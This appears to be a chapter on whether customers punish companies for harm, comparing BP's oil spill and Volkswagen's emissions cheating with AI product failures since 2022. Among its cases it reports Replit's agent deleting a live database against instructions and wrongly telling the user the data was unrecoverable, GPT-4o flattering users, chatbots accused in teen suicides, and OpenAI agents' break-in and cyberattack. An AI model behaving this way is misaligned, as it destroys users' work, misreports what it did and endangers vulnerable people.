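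## The Deepwater Horizon spill and Volkswagen's diesel fraud

The harm from lead, asbestos and social media was slow, hidden or disputed, which could explain why so few buyers reacted to it. The 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico was sudden, visible and undisputed, and a camera on the seabed filmed it live. Five years later Volkswagen admitted, within days of a public accusation, that it had rigged its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. If buyers overlook harm to other people only because they can't see it, BP and Volkswagen should have lost a lot of business.

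### The spill and BP's shares

On April 20, 2010, gas escaped from a well the oil company BP was drilling off Louisiana and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had leased. The explosion killed eleven men, nine of whom worked for the rig's owner, Transocean. Oil ran from the well for 87 days. Government scientists estimated the total at about 206 million gallons, although the court that later considered BP's penalty put it at 134 million. The spill closed fisheries, kept tourists away from beach hotels and fouled marshes, but it did not affect the quality of the gasoline BP sold to its customers.

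BP's market value fell from about $189 billion on the day of the explosion to about $85 billion in late June. After BP capped the well, the shares regained roughly half of that loss, and they ended the year about 27 percent below their price before the spill.

McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash (2022), in *Penalties for industrial accidents*, compared BP with a weighted blend of other companies that had closely tracked it before the spill. On a survey score running from −100 to +100, BP's reputation fell more than 50 points relative to the blend. It recovered almost half of that within 18 months but was still about 15 points behind at the end of 2017. They found no statistically significant effect on BP's stock returns over the seven years after the spill.

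A share that drops once and then grows at the normal rate shows normal returns from then on, even though shareholders haven't recovered their loss. McGuire and colleagues note that BP never made up its first drop. Their test was also weak, because many of the 187 companies in the blend swung as widely as BP did. They estimate a shortfall of about 27 percent over two years, which is large but too imprecise to separate from chance.

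### Who received BP's money

On June 16, eight weeks after the explosion, BP promised a $20 billion fund for people with claims against it, following a meeting with President Obama. Federal law at the time capped an oil company's liability for economic damage from an offshore spill at $75 million, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. BP gave up that protection while the spill was still in the news.

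By January 2018 the spill had cost BP about $65 billion (Bousso, 2018, *BP Deepwater Horizon costs balloon to $65 billion*), and the court-supervised program for businesses and residents had handled nearly 400,000 claims. Shareholders did not bear the full cost, because it also lowered BP's tax bills. When the total was $61.6 billion, BP (2016) put the cost after tax at $44.0 billion, a reduction of more than a quarter.

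| Recipient or purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Federal penalty under the Clean Water Act | 5.5 |
| Restoring the Gulf's natural resources | 7.1 |
| Economic claims of the five Gulf states | 4.9 |
| More than 400 local governments | up to 1.0 |
| Settlement of the federal criminal case | 4.0 |
| Clean-up, businesses, individuals and other costs | about 42 |

The first four amounts come from a single settlement in July 2015, which Fortune's *BP to pay 18 billion to settle all federal state claims* (2015) describes. The Clean Water Act sets penalties per barrel spilled, up to $4,300 for gross negligence, which a judge had found in 2014. The spill was 134 million gallons, or 3.19 million barrels, so BP faced a penalty of up to $13.7 billion. The government sought $13 billion and accepted $5.5 billion. BP's shares rose more than 4 percent on the news, The Independent reported, because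 investors had feared worse.

BP pleaded guilty in 2012 to eleven counts of manslaughter, among other crimes. Prosecutors also charged several individuals, but nobody went to prison.

### What drivers did at the pump

BP's filling stations offer an unusually direct test of whether buyers punish harm to other people, because a driver angry about the spill could often switch to a rival just by crossing the road. *Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2014) tracks prices at 5,526 stations east of the Rocky Mountains from January 2009 to December 2010. Its sales data cover 4,997 stations, but only sales to holders of one type of fuel card, which companies and town governments give their drivers.

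They subtracted the wholesale price from the pump price to estimate each station's margin. They then compared BP stations with other brands' stations in zip codes that had no BP station, because nearby rivals might have changed their own prices in response. During the spill, margins rose by 5.6 cents a gallon at the comparison stations and by 4.5 cents at BP stations, so the estimated effect of the spill was a 1.1-cent reduction in BP stations' margins.

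| Effect on BP stations, relative to other stations | Margin per gallon | Sales to card holders |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | −2.9 cents | −4.2% |
| June 2010 | −1.5 cents | −7.5% |
| Whole spill, late April to mid-September | −1.1 cents | −4.2% |
| December 2010 | −0.7 cents | −4.8% |

At its worst, in May, the fall in price cut a typical station's margin by about 18 percent. The reaction was strongest around the time Americans searched online for news of the spill most often. The effect on prices mostly faded after the well was sealed in September, but the effect on sales lasted longer, and the data end too soon to show when it faded. Card holders may also differ from ordinary drivers.

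Much of this punishment did not fall on BP. Independent dealers owned or leased most BP-branded stations, so a boycott also hurt local business owners who had nothing to do with the well. BP could sell other brands the fuel that those stations didn't need.

From 2000 to 2008, BP ran an advertising campaign called "Beyond Petroleum", with a green and yellow sun as its logo, and in a 2008 survey a third of respondents considered BP a green brand. Barrage and colleagues found that after the spill, BP's prices fell less in areas where the campaign had been heavier, and that this protection was greatest in places with many hybrid cars and environmentalists. Klein and Leffler's account of advertising as collateral suggests the opposite, that a company has more to lose when it breaks a promise it has advertised.

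BP might have advertised more where people already liked it, so to rule this out the researchers used the number of elections for mayor, governor and senator in each area. Political ads crowd out other ads, and election dates have nothing to do with drivers' opinions of BP. An extra $3.6 million of spending on BP's campaign in an area reduced the fall in price by 1.44 cents, which was nearly the whole fall. In areas with little advertising, BP's share of stations also shrank by about 6 percent in the months after the spill, probably because some dealers changed brands.

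Their explanation is that the ads made drivers more willing to attribute the spill to bad luck. A national commission blamed a series of mistakes by BP and its contractors, many of which had saved them time and money. If appearing to care for nature reduces a company's punishment for a spill, the company can spend money on its image and too little on safety.

### How Volkswagen deceived its buyers

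Volkswagen sold its diesels in America as clean cars, but their software detected laboratory tests and switched the emission controls fully on for them. It could recognize a test because the steering wheel stays still while the car runs through a fixed series of speeds. On the road, the software cut the controls back, which saved fuel and wear on the exhaust filter. *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health* (Barrett, Speth and colleagues, 2015) examines the cars sold from 2008 to 2015 and cites tests in which they emitted 10 to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. These gases help form ozone and fine particles, which cause heart and lung disease.

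No owner could see or smell the difference. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by driving the cars with measuring equipment in the trunk, and the EPA made the accusation public on September 18, 2015, about seven years after sales began. The public then learned of the deceit, but the illness the deceit caused has never been visible in the way that oil on a beach is.

The public breathed the excess emissions from Volkswagen's cars. Barrett and colleagues estimate that those emissions through 2015 would cause 59 early deaths in the United States, with a range of 10 to 150, and put the social cost at about $450 million. They also estimate that fixing every car by the end of 2016 would avert about 130 more early deaths. A second study, *Public health impact and economic costs of Volkswagen's lack of compliance* (2016), estimates 5 to 50 deaths from a single year of driving. Nobody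 can identify the individual victims, because their illnesses look the same as illnesses with other causes.

Europe had far more of the cars. *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles* (Chossière, Malina and colleagues, 2017) gives a total of 11 million worldwide, including about 2.6 million in Germany, where average emissions on the road were more than four times the European limit. According to Corporations and Health Watch's *Public health impact of excess nitrous oxides emissions from Volkswagen diesel*, Chossière and colleagues estimate that the cars in Germany alone would cause 1,200 early deaths across Europe.

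The owners, as customers, suffered a different harm. They had paid for clean cars and not received them, and their cars lost more than a tenth of their resale value within weeks of the accusation. Repairs that made the cars legal could also make them use more fuel. Before the accusation, though, the cheat had given the owners slightly better cars.

### What Volkswagen paid, and to whom

Volkswagen's main American settlement, in June 2016, was worth up to $14.7 billion. About $10 billion of it was for owners, who could sell their cars back at the pre-scandal price and receive another $5,100 to $10,000. A further $2.7 billion went into a fund to cut nitrogen oxides from other sources, such as old trucks and buses, and the company had to invest $2 billion in electric-car charging and related projects. The buybacks also helped the public by taking polluting cars off the road.

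In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid a further $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. A judge sentenced an engineer, James Liang, to 40 months in prison and a manager, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. Later settlements over larger engines brought Volkswagen's total US costs above $20 billion.

European owners generally received less. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2020 that Volkswagen owed damages to buyers it had deceived, minus an amount for the distance they had driven. That year the company offered about €830 million to some 260,000 German owners, or roughly €3,200 each, and in 2022 it agreed to pay £193 million to 91,000 people in England and Wales. German prosecutors had fined it €1 billion in 2018. The fine went to the state of Lower Saxony, which holds a fifth of the voting rights in Volkswagen.

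The criminal cases in Germany took much longer. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, received a suspended sentence in 2023. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers and sent two of them to prison. The trial of Martin Winterkorn, who ran Volkswagen until the scandal, opened in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health.

These payments bear little relation to the number of deaths. The estimated death toll from the cars is about twenty times as high in Germany as in America, but Volkswagen paid much more in America, where owners could sue together and the EPA could demand large penalties. The two American pollution remedies alone cost about ten times the $450 million at which Barrett and colleagues valued the harm to health. Volkswagen paid so much because it had lied to regulators and customers. Road tests later found that many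 other makers' diesels also exceeded the European limits, but few of those companies had to make similar payments.

### Volkswagen's customers and its neighbors

Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value, some €25 billion, in the first two trading days after the accusation. They regained their old price around the end of 2017. The Volkswagen brand's American sales fell from about 367,000 cars in 2014 to 323,000 in 2016, then began to recover. Part of that fall came not from a boycott but from the company having to stop selling diesels, which had made up about a fifth of its American sales. Worldwide, the Volkswagen group sold more cars in 2016 than in any earlier year and overtook Toyota as the largest carmaker.

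The Volkswagen scandal also hurt other German carmakers. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that it lowered the value American buyers put on these companies' cars by $2,057 on average and cut their annual sales by 34.6 percent. An earlier version of the study estimated a loss of about 105,000 cars worth $5.2 billion, mainly because of damaged reputation and partly because buyers turned away from diesel. The 34.6 percent estimate is hard to reconcile with the sales these companies reported for 2016, which fell by about a tenth at BMW and hardly changed at Mercedes-Benz. Still, some decline is plausible, because buyers who had trusted "German engineering" had reason to doubt all of it. McGuire and colleagues found no such effect on other oil companies after BP's spill.

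### How much was law and how much was lost business

A rough calculation allows BP's losses at the pump to be compared with its legal bill. Assuming its American stations sold 15 billion gallons a year, or 6.25 billion during the five months of the spill, a price cut of 1.1 cents a gallon on the fuel they sold cost about $66 million. Losing 4.2 percent of the volume at a margin of 16.3 cents a gallon cost another $43 million. If these losses had continued forever, their present value at 5 percent interest would have been about $5.3 billion.

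Over the next four years, the Volkswagen brand's American sales fell short of their 2014 level by about 100,000 cars in all. If each of those cars would have earned $5,000, the shortfall comes to about $500 million.

| | BP | Volkswagen in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal penalties, compensation and clean-up | $65 billion | More than $20 billion |
| Estimated lost business | $0.1 billion during the spill, $5.3 billion if it never ended | $0.5 billion |
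| Lost business per $100 of legal cost | 17 cents to $8 | About $2.50 |

The Volkswagen figure could be several times too low if its sales would otherwise have grown, but even $5 billion would be only a quarter of the legal bill. BP's accounts show no sign of a larger loss elsewhere. In the quarter of the spill, its cash flow from operations, excluding spill costs, rose 31 percent to $8.9 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP reports $32 billion charge related to gulf oil spill*. Governments also kept doing business with BP, which reached new agreements in Azerbaijan, Egypt, China and Indonesia after the end of March, according to Oilfield Technology's *BP sets out Gulf of Mexico costs*.

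Share prices support the same conclusion, since the legal bill accounts for most or all of the fall in each company's value, as it does for environmental violations on average. At the end of 2010 BP was worth about $50 billion less than before the spill, and the eventual cost after tax was at least $44 billion. Volkswagen's scandal cost it more than €30 billion worldwide, which is more than its shares lost in the first two days. These comparisons are rough, because investors in 2010 and 2015 were guessing at the bill and other news moved both shares.

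Visible harm did bring a faster and harsher legal response. BP set up its fund in eight weeks and Volkswagen reached its main American settlement in nine months, while Clarence Borel's widow had to wait decades after her husband first handled asbestos. Buyers also reacted quickly, but their response cost BP about a cent a gallon for a few months.

Even legal compensation went mostly to damage that people could see and count. BP's money has rebuilt marshes and compensated hotels for empty rooms. But fifteen years after the spill, few of the clean-up workers and residents who blamed the oil for their illnesses had received significant compensation, according to the Associated Press's *15 years after Deepwater Horizon oil spill, lawsuits stall* (2025), and many had struggled to get a court to hear their cases.

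## AI failures since 2022 that hurt customers and users

American Volkswagen owners got about $10 billion because they were customers who could show what they had lost. Many failures of AI products since 2022 have also hurt the people who bought or used them, and market discipline is most likely to work in these cases.

Each AI failure belongs under whoever bore the main harm, whether customers, users or third parties. Four other facts show how the company was punished: how buyers responded, how the share price moved, what the company had to pay by law, and how long all this took. Classifying failures takes some judgment. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot is both its customer and its user. She can cancel if it loses her files, but if it gives her bad medical advice, she may never realize the advice was bad. Cases like the bad medical advice belong under users, because being able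 to cancel is little use to someone who cannot judge the product.

### What the incident databases record

The researcher Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, inspired by the aviation accident reports that have helped airlines avoid repeating mistakes. Anyone can submit an incident, and the site encourages people to do so when in doubt. A roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026) lists 148 new entries for May, June and July 2026. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second monitor that gathers news articles automatically. In the autumn of 2026, the monitor showed about 18,489 incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm).

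*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged these two collections with a third, removed duplicates and kept only cases in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Two AI models did most of the sorting, and one of them agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents.

These incidents are not a random sample of AI failures. The databases draw mainly on news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes, and Allmendinger and colleagues warn that they overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. If a company quietly refunds an angry customer, the databases don't record it. They also don't count the people who used a product without trouble, so they cannot show how often products fail. The best-known cases show what happens to a company when a failure gets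 noticed, but they are even less typical, because they became famous and left public records of dates, payments and court papers.

Company filings hint at which failures managers expect to cost them money. Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to these filings by type of harm. The companies had disclosed the relevant type for 67 percent of system failures, in which the product made errors, broke down or came under attack, but for 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. This fits the detergent example, in which only the ruined linen threatens the company's profits. But the researchers measured what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. The sample also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had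 more incidents than any listed company except Google's parent, Alphabet.

### Share prices after AI incidents

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. Share prices fell after the failures, and more so at small companies and in recent years. Accuracy failures caused the largest falls, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. This order roughly matches what Klein and Leffler's theory predicts, since an inaccurate answer usually harms the person who asked for it, while an unfair hiring tool harms applicants who never bought it. The match is inexact because a safety failure can injure either a customer or a passer-by.

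*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) gives a far larger estimate, an average short-term abnormal return of −21.04 percent for five American companies. The rest of the financial industry lost 0.13 percent over three days. The British financial companies that mistreated their customers or investors lost only 2.62 percent, and five companies are too few to support an average loss eight times as large. If two of the five had each lost half their value for some other reason, that would account for nearly the whole average. The five also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than companies without AI incidents. The incidents may have caused this, or the companies may already have been in trouble.

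Investors may also react before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied American companies outside the technology industry. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, the fifth of companies with the worst ESG ratings had abnormal returns of −2.9 percent, while the fifth with the best ratings gained about 1 percent. The gap was widest among companies most exposed to AI, and it came mainly from ratings on social matters such as privacy and data security. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to worry about AI accidents at badly run companies.

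Ceccarelli and Wang also find that over 2023 and 2024, a portfolio that bought the badly rated, AI-exposed companies and bet against the well-rated ones gained about 55 percent. They treat this gain as investors' reward for holding riskier shares, but it would look much the same if investors had overreacted in December 2022 and then corrected themselves.

### Four failures that customers could see

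In February 2023 Google announced Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, with a short promotional clip in which Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system. Another telescope had taken the first such picture in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, and Alphabet's shares fell 7.7 percent that day, a loss of about $100 billion. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of chatbot failures, gives this as its most significant example of harm to a company that deploys AI.

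The American market fell about 1.1 percent that day, so the abnormal return was closer to −6.5 percent, or roughly $85 billion. That loss did not measure harm to customers, because Google did not open Bard to the public until March 21. Microsoft had presented a Bing search chatbot the day before the fall, and *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) notes that Alphabet's loss coincided with wider criticism of its readiness in AI. Investors probably feared that Google would lose its search business to a better product. They paid little attention when a blogger showed a few days later that Microsoft's demonstration had also contained errors. Google began testing Bard with outside users the same week, and by mid-May Alphabet's shares were above their price before the error.

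An error by Air Canada's chatbot cost a customer money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which *When AI Fails, What Works?* gives as US$482. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.

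Air Canada's chatbot had disappeared from its website by the time newspapers covered the ruling. *When AI Fails, What Works?* describes a notable loss of public trust, but the airline's revenue rose about 2 percent in 2024, to C$22.3 billion, so any lost bookings were too few to show in its accounts. The legal penalty was also small compared with the effort of claiming it. If only one misled passenger in a hundred took such a case to a tribunal, and each had lost C$650, the airline would pay an average of about C$8 per misled passenger.

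Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software, responded faster to its customers. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build an app when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. Lemkin described the incident on social media as it happened. Within days Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had apologized, promised a refund and begun separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

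All the conditions for market discipline held in Lemkin's case. He paid for the product, noticed the damage at once, knew who had caused it and could have switched to any of several rivals. He did not need to leave, because a public complaint threatened to drive other customers away from Replit. Lemkin went on using Replit, and that September the company raised money at a valuation of $3 billion. The fix did not reach the rest of the industry. The AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* concerns a later case in which Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, reportedly deleted the live data of DataTalks.Club, an online course provider.

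The Australian government had far more resources than Lemkin, but it missed the faults in a report it bought. It paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalizes job seekers who break the conditions of their benefits. The employment department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a legal academic in Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book she had not written, then found other invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version in early October, disclosed it had used an AI model, and agreed to repay the last installment of its fee.

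The department said that the report's findings and recommendations had not changed. Within days of the refund, Deloitte announced that it would give Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to its 470,000 employees. The partial refund cost Deloitte little, but clients pay a consulting firm largely for its reputation, so Deloitte had a strong reason to correct the report quickly once an outsider had read the footnotes.

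### An update that users liked in testing

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. No court or regulator had ordered it to, and the correction was as quick as buyers of ordinary consumer goods could hope for.

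In early May, OpenAI described how the update had passed its checks. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small share of users seemed to like it in a trial, and OpenAI released it.

A trial of this kind measures popularity well but is poor at detecting rare harm. Suppose a company gives the old version of a chatbot to 100,000 people and a more flattering version to another 100,000. The next day, 60,000 of the first group return and 61,000 of the second, a difference too large to be chance. Suppose also that the flattery pushes one user in 200,000 into a serious crisis. The trial would produce an average of 0.5 such crises, so the company would probably see none. If it then released the flattering version to 500 million people,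 it would seriously harm about 2,500 of them.

Other evidence suggests that people like being flattered. In experiments with about 1,600 people, the computer scientist Myra Cheng and her colleagues had some participants discuss a personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. These participants became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, but they rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that chatbot again. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that in OpenAI's tests, users returned more often to the flattering version of ChatGPT.

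The April complaints show that users will reject flattery when it becomes ridiculous. Milder flattery is harder to notice, and the person receiving it has the least reason to complain.

### Lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He was using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, in the first widely reported suit of its kind. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

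Character.AI began announcing new protections for minors around the time Garcia sued, and a year later it said it would bar people under 18 from open-ended conversations. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TechCrunch that earlier protections had driven away much of its under-18 audience and that he expected to lose more. By the company's own count, under-18s made up less than a tenth of its audience.

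Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from letting his family find out. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's defense that he had misused the product. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company introduced parental controls about a month after the parents sued. The case appears to have reached neither a verdict nor a settlement by early December 2026.

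He died two weeks before OpenAI released the April update, so its withdrawal could not have helped him. GPT-4o itself stayed in use for most of another year. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes a suit over Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who reportedly died on February 12, 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her seizure medicine and urged her to hide it from her doctors. OpenAI removed the model from its consumer app on February 13, as it had announced in January.

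Other people often cannot see this harm in time either. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claim that, 23 days before he died, he asked ChatGPT about ending his life and it alerted nobody. His mother was asleep in the same house. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, filed this suit and two others against OpenAI in October 2026.

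The allegations remain unproven, and proving what caused a suicide is difficult. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die whether or not ChatGPT made matters worse, and it may have helped others. A jury has to decide how ChatGPT affected one person, usually from the chat records, which preserve more evidence than insulation workers had of the asbestos dust they breathed.

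### The states sue OpenAI

States have turned to consumer protection law against OpenAI, as they did against Meta. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and on October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own courts. According to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), the states claim that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk.

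The eight states' suits against OpenAI share lawyers and long identical passages, and many of their claims resemble those that Meta had just settled, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. The states want fines, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that they also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI says that it has built protections for young people that many rival products lack, and that rules should apply to the whole industry.

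Oregon followed on November 17, claiming losses of at least $2.035 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) explains that the figure depends on how many Oregon children use ChatGPT or have access to it, so it is an opening claim, not a measure of proven harm. California sued the same week, mainly over a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. None of these cases had produced a reported penalty by early December 2026.

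Oregon's complaint also shows how hard it is for a parent to judge the product. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections and parental controls. The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested it with more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, and a quarter of the time the chatbot offered no hotline, professional or other source of help. A parent who tried it only with homework questions would not have seen these failures.

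### Whether users left

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025 and 800 million that October, after the flattery scandal and the Raine family's suit. Many people could have left without reducing the total, and ChatGPT might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but there is no sign of a mass departure.

The clearest revolt by users was in favor of GPT-4o, the model at the center of the lawsuits. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which the company described as less inclined to flatter. So many people objected that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Many said they missed its warmth, though some had built their work around it or preferred its writing. The complaints worked because they came from customers, and they kept the model available for longer. OpenAI said that by January 2026 only about 0.1 percent of its users still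 chose GPT-4o on a given day.

Oregon's complaint quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that people "rely on ChatGPT too much" and that this "feels really bad" to him. A person who relies on a chatbot for every decision is unlikely to cancel it, even if it gives poor advice.

| Incident | Who bore the harm | Buyers' response | Legal penalty | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard demonstration, 2023 | Alphabet's shareholders; Bard had no public users yet | None possible; shares fell 7.7% | None | Two days from announcement to share-price fall |
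| Air Canada's chatbot, 2022 | One passenger | No visible loss of bookings | C$812 | 15 months from purchase to ruling |
| Replit's agent, 2025 | One customer, who recovered his data | Public complaint, but he stayed | None; company promised a refund | Days |
| Deloitte's report, 2025 | Australian government | Accepted a corrected report | None; company repaid part of its fee | About three months from publication to refund |
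| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Users who trusted its praise | Liked it in trials, then complained | None | Three days to the start of withdrawal |
| Character.AI, 2024 | Teenage users and their families | Many teenagers left after the company added protections | Settlement on undisclosed terms | 23 months from Sewell Setzer's death to settlement |
| Raine lawsuit, 2025 | A teenage user and his family | Total number of users kept growing | None by early December 2026 | Four months from death to lawsuit; still open |
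| Suits by Florida, Oregon and the eight states, 2026 | Children and other users, according to the states | No visible mass departure | None by early December 2026; Oregon seeks at least $2.035 billion | Still open |

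## AI failures since 2022 that hurt third parties

Jason Lemkin could push Replit into fixing its agent because he paid for it and other paying customers were watching. A pedestrian whom a robotaxi runs over can't put the same pressure on the taxi company if she isn't a customer. If the detergent example is right, the company will probably lose little business over her injury and receive most of its punishment from courts and regulators.

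Six cases test this prediction. They count as harm to third parties under the same sorting rule as before, as does the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

### The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software misjudged the collision and pulled over toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

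California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented the accident by leaving out the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play officials the full video over a bad internet connection and had not described what it showed. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every city, and soon changed the software that had made the taxi pull over. By the end of the year, its chief executive had resigned and the company had dismissed nine executives and about a quarter of its staff.

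Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines, all for how it reported the accident. It also reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis. *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024) puts spending on Cruise since 2016 at more than $10 billion.

Cruise had thousands of employees and closed after hurting one person, but this is not a clear exception to the prediction, because its customers did not cause the closure. They had no rides to refuse once the cars were off the road, and they had not lost interest in driverless taxis. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept running in San Francisco, and its paid rides across all its cities rose from roughly 10,000 a week in summer 2023 to more than 150,000 in October 2024.

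The effects of the lost permits, the lost trust, and the fines and settlement can be separated only roughly. The suspension applied only in California. No regulator had ordered Cruise to stop in Texas or Arizona, where the company said it was pausing to rebuild public trust, although it may also have feared more suspensions. The fines and settlement were trivial next to Cruise's 2023 loss of about $2.7 billion, or more than $7 million a day.

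*GM to retreat from robotaxis* (Krisher, 2024) reports that GM blamed its retreat on the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". This explanation is believable, though companies tend to give flattering reasons for a retreat. Ford and Volkswagen had closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in October 2022 because profits were too far off, without any comparable accident. The suspension probably hastened GM's decision by leaving Cruise more than a year behind Waymo, while cost was why GM did not pay to catch up. An investor's withdrawal is a form of market discipline, but GM would have had the same motive if a harmless software fault had kept the cars off the road for a year.

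### A bystander and Tesla's Autopilot

The largest verdict against Tesla's Autopilot came in 2025, over a crash in April 2019. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. His car ran off the end of a road at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

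On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami set the plaintiffs' compensation at $129 million and held Tesla one-third responsible, making its share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer. The trial judge let the award stand in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

Investors hardly reacted to the verdict. Tesla's shares fell about 1.8 percent that day, while the American market fell 1.6 percent, so the abnormal return was close to zero. The award was about 0.025 percent of the company's market value. Tesla delivered about 9 percent fewer cars in 2025 than in 2024, but buyers had several other reasons to stay away, including stronger competition and Elon Musk's politics.

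Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. The recall came before the verdict but after pressure from a federal regulator investigating Autopilot crashes, and more than four years after Benavides Leon died.

Buyers have some reason to want a safer Autopilot, since a crash can kill the driver as easily as a bystander. But the bystanders did better in court than the customers. Tesla won two California jury trials in 2023, one brought by an injured Tesla owner and one over another owner's death. Unlike Benavides Leon, the owners had seen Tesla's warnings and chosen to use the system. The three crashes also differed in other ways, so her status as a bystander may not have decided the case.

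### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied more than 60 billion images of faces from the internet without asking the people in them. Its clients get the service they pay for: when a police officer uploads a photo of a stranger, the system finds other photos of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. Of its 236 clients, 190 are police, federal investigative or military bodies, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

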